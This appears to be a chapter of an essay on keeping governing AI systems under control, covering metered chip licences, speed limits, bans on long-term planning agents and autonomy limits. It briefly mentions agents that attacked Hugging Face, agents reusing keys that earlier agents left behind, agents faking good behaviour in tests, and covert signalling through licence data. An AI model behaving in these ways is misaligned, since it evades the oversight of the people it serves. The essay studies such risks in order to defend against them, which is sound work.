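If people read the notes and decide what happens next, they can stop the chain. Their control depends on how much they understand and how long they take. Members of parliament might debate the first few annual plans carefully, then start approving them unread because the earlier ones worked. The AIs in the chain would then in practice be governing the river, even though none had formal authority or ran for more than a minute.

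Competition would push in the same direction. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of people and chess programs used to beat programs playing alone. Tournaments for such teams seem to have died out as the programs improved, presumably because the humans no longer helped. Government is less predictable than chess, and voters may insist on human leaders for reasons other than skill. But in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company already asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need.

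Long-horizon AI wouldn't have to be overwhelmingly better for people to adopt it. One commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay suggested that almost everyone might switch if the advantage were equal to 50% more computing power, unless regulators and the public agreed that such systems were too dangerous. Christiano expected that deliberately focusing on narrow, short-term systems could postpone the worst problems significantly, though not indefinitely.

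A parliament that relies on short runs could at least check how much its policy depends on old notes. Every few years, it could ask a fresh copy for a plan, giving it the maps, the measurements and the law but none of the earlier copies' notes. If the new plan differed greatly from the one in force, the members would have good reason to find out why before approving the old one for another year.

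## Time limits in law and hardware

A parliament that runs one AI in its own building can enforce a one-hour limit with a clock and a power switch. This doesn't work if the AI's owner wants to keep it running, or if the machines are in another country. Some researchers have therefore proposed chips that stop working unless someone renews their permission to run, and others want to restrict AI that plans far ahead.

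In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, because he thinks nobody could control one. The tools he would use to enforce this ban could also limit a system that people had decided to run.

### Metered licences and speed limits

A *metered licence* lets a user run or train a model for a set amount of time, or for a set number of operations or tokens. When the licence runs out, the user needs new permission from a "governor", as Aguirre calls it in *How to not build AGI*. A one-hour licence limits run time, while a licence for 10²⁰ operations limits compute.

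A *speed limit* caps operations per second. On its own it restricts neither run time nor total computation, but a licence for a fixed time together with a speed limit restricts both, since

total operations ≤ speed limit × licensed time.

Aguirre suggests starting with a speed limit of 10²⁰ operations per second and a cap of 10²⁷ operations on all the computation behind a model's output, including its training. A system running at the speed limit would do 10²⁷ operations in about 116 days.

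These caps would hardly affect a one-hour run. At 10²⁰ operations per second, the river AI could do 3.6 × 10²³ operations in its hour. By Bostrom's lower estimate of the human brain's computing speed, that equals a million person-hours of thought, twice what 10,000 copies running at 50 times human speed would do in the same time. Aguirre expects regulators to adjust his numbers, and parliament would need a far lower speed limit if it wanted officials to follow what the AI was doing.

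Aguirre would also give each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a similar proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, to keep chips from forming large clusters. Because training a large model currently requires very fast connections between chips, this would limit the size of the models developers could train. It would do less to restrain many copies of a finished model, which can cooperate by exchanging ordinary text, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did on a message board.

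Compute caps also weaken as AI programs become more efficient. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the most capable systems improved at that rate, in five years developers could do with 10²⁵ operations roughly what takes 10²⁷ today.

### One renewal

Suppose the river AI runs on licensed chips, and parliament renews the licence every ten minutes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design by James Petrie in which each chip has an allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. To renew its allowance, the chip generates a new random number and sends it to the governor. If the governor agrees, it signs a licence for that number with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature and refills its allowance. Nobody can reuse an old licence, because each request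 has a different number. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a chip shut down or slow severely if no valid licence arrives.

In Aguirre's account, the governor would by default be the company that sold the chips, but a licence could require signatures from several parties. Parliament might give keys to five bodies, including the two regions, and require any three signatures, in which case three refusals would stop the AI. If it required all five, a single refusal would stop the AI, so a region that disliked the emerging plan could end the work.

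*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that the authority consider current risks, legal status and compliance with safety rules. The chip provides very little of this information. Aguirre says the oversight could work without direct access to data or models. That protects privacy, but a governor who sees only operation counts can't tell a fair settlement from one that leaves a region defenceless against its neighbour.

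The key-holders would also have only ten minutes to review everything that a much faster AI had done since the last renewal. They would probably let software renew the licence unless somebody objected. The licence would then be an ordinary off switch, useful only if someone noticed a problem. Longer licences would give the key-holders more time to review, but the AI could also run for longer after an alarm, because refusing a renewal stops the AI only when the current licence runs out.

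A refusal stops the licensed chips and any other work they were doing, but not a copy of the AI on older chips that have no meter. It also doesn't recall a plan parliament has already received or cancel passwords the AI has copied. At OpenAI, new agents regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind.

### How close the hardware is

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale and puts on-chip metering in the second-lowest category, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the metering, and that the new chips would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. If the companies started now, the chips would be widespread enough between 2032 and 2034.

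Aguirre is more optimistic and says the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, does have counters that track its operations. But Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against cheating, because their designers meant them for debugging and users can access them through the chip's built-in software. They might be good enough for a cloud company that wants to obey the law.

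Petrie's design is harder to defeat because it spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100, but *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that flaws in the circuits could block legitimate use. The random numbers also require about 10 kilobytes of output, as much as a few pages of text, which may worry owners of data centres with no outside connection. An AI that could tamper with those numbers might use them to send messages out.

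A licence measured in hours also needs a clock that the chip's owner can't change. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses clocks and secure meters, among other components. It says that protecting chips from physical tampering needs more research, especially if the attacker might be a government.

Simpler methods already work when the owner of the chips cooperates. Cloud companies record each customer's hours on each chip so they can bill for them, and they could cut a customer off after an hour. Parliament could therefore enforce a run-time limit on an AI in a rented data centre today, but not on a foreign army's AI.

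### Restricting AI that plans far ahead

Michael Cohen, who designed the sealed-room AI, has also proposed a law about planning horizons, in a 2024 *Science* article with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, quotes their main recommendation, which is that regulators should not let developers build sufficiently capable *long-term planning agents* and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

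Cohen discussed the definition of a long-term planning agent in September 2024 with Jakub Kraus, who hosts an AI policy podcast. Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to do more for a given goal over a long time horizon. The ban would cover only agents capable of escaping human control. Cohen accepts that some of these would be harmless or even "magnificent", but he thinks nobody yet knows how to build those. The definition sets no length for a "long" time horizon, which could be a month or a decade, so a law would need to set one.

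Testing can't easily settle which agents are safe. A realistic test would give the agent a chance to escape human control, and it might succeed. Regulators could fake the opportunity, but Cohen expects that a sufficiently advanced agent would recognise that it was fake and behave well until it was released.

Cohen would therefore have regulators look at how developers make a system. They would list the abilities that an agent would need to escape control, then estimate the level of training and resources that could produce them. They would ban long-term planning agents above that level. He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects their actions to stay within roughly human ability. But he doesn't count chatbots as pure imitators once developers have also trained them with reinforcement learning.

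Osogami (2025) points out in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* that training compute is the only specific test of danger that Cohen and his co-authors suggest. Cohen himself calls the test crude. Training compute also does not measure a model's planning horizon, because a developer can use the same amount of computation to train one model to plan tomorrow's water supply and another to plan the next century's.

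Watching the AI doesn't solve this problem. Suppose two AI sluice controllers both inspect a dam. One has the goal of making the dam last for a century. The other plans only one day ahead and inspects the dam because an engineer's approval raises that day's score. A regulator who saw only the inspections couldn't tell the two controllers apart.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, also criticize existing tests, which they say confuse an agent's ability with its tendency to pursue goals independently. They worry, too, that an agent could manipulate its outputs. They would instead train *probes*, simple statistical models that read a network's internal activity, to measure "goal persistence", or how steadily a system pursues a goal despite obstacles. Regulators could then set a maximum level of goal persistence.

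Boddy and Joseph have not yet shown that this works. Goal persistence also differs from a planning horizon, since an agent could overcome every obstacle for an hour without caring what happened afterwards.

Osogami, who works at IBM, would count actions instead. He thinks regulators would struggle to define one run of an AI when runs can pass results to one another. Under his proposal, developers would list the actions an agent may take and set an *autonomy limit*, the number of them it may take in a row before a human steps in. Regulators could allow T actions once they had strong evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions were very safe. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions, so a limit of 100, applied to all the agents together, would have required a person to step in about 176 times.

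The step from T − 1 to T is the weak point, because if an AI needs ten actions to gain power, all its nine-action sequences may look harmless, and the regulator would then allow the tenth. Osogami also has no solution yet for separate agents that end up cooperating by chance.

Even a well-written limit may be hard to enforce. Kolt (2026), one of Cohen's co-authors, warns that monitoring and enforcement might not work against AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

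### The law so far

The main existing rules are based on training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Osogami estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is over the threshold, at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. But crossing the threshold doesn't make a model illegal, and a model's training compute doesn't depend on how long it later runs.

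In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report large training runs, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The United Kingdom tests models by voluntary agreement with developers. According to Ansari, neither country has an independent technical way to check how much computation developers report using. Neither the order nor the agreements set a limit on how long an AI may run or how far ahead it may plan.

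The EU's reporting duty has had some effect. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. Such reports can help regulators respond to an incident, but they come after it has happened.

The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require location checks on advanced chips to prevent smuggling. *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that a House committee approved the bill in March. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to include it in their annual defence bill.

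But the bill would not create metered licences. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund defends the bill in *The Chip Security Act*, which quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. That clause doesn't forbid kill switches, although the group says the bill does.

### What else parliament would need

| Measure | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for a set time | run time | computation, unless there is also a speed limit |
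| Licence for a set number of operations | compute | how long the AI runs |
| Speed limit | operations per second | run time and total computation |
| Cap on linked chips | the size of one cluster | cooperation between clusters |
| Ban on capable long-term planners | planning horizon in principle, training compute in practice | damage that a short-sighted AI ignores |
| Autonomy limit | actions in a row without a person | how much one action can do |
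| EU AI Act threshold | none of the four; it adds duties for providers | how long a model runs and how far ahead it plans |

None of these measures limits how long an AI can govern. Parliament can do that without special chips by passing a law that ends the AI's authority after an hour. Officials would have to refuse the AI's later orders, even if it was still running.

Parliament would also have to restrict what the AI can do during the hour. It could adopt Osogami's idea of a permitted list, letting the AI read records and write a plan but giving it no access to sluices, bank accounts or other computers. This would rule out the fastest kinds of damage. It would not prevent a bad plan, which is harmful only if people carry it out.

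The plan should therefore take effect only after a delay. A week would be too short, given that Anthropic took months to discover some of its own incidents. A year would give engineers time to check the rainfall estimates and lawyers time to look for clauses that make the quotas hard to repeal. If parliament passed the binding version of the law, that law would have to include both the delay and parliament's power to reject the plan.

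Some mistakes will appear only after the plan is in force. Parliament could try the new quotas for five years before building anything, keep the old treaty ready in case they failed, and hold a new vote before each dam. This would slow the settlement down, and the regions might keep arguing in the hope of winning the next vote. But changing a quota is much easier than removing a reservoir.

Somebody would also have to pay for the repairs. Aguirre wants developers of highly capable, general and autonomous AI to be liable for harm even if nobody can prove they were careless. Unlike a licence, this liability could continue after the AI had stopped. But if a dam fails after forty years, the developer may no longer exist. Parliament might therefore require a deposit, as some governments do for cleaning up mines.
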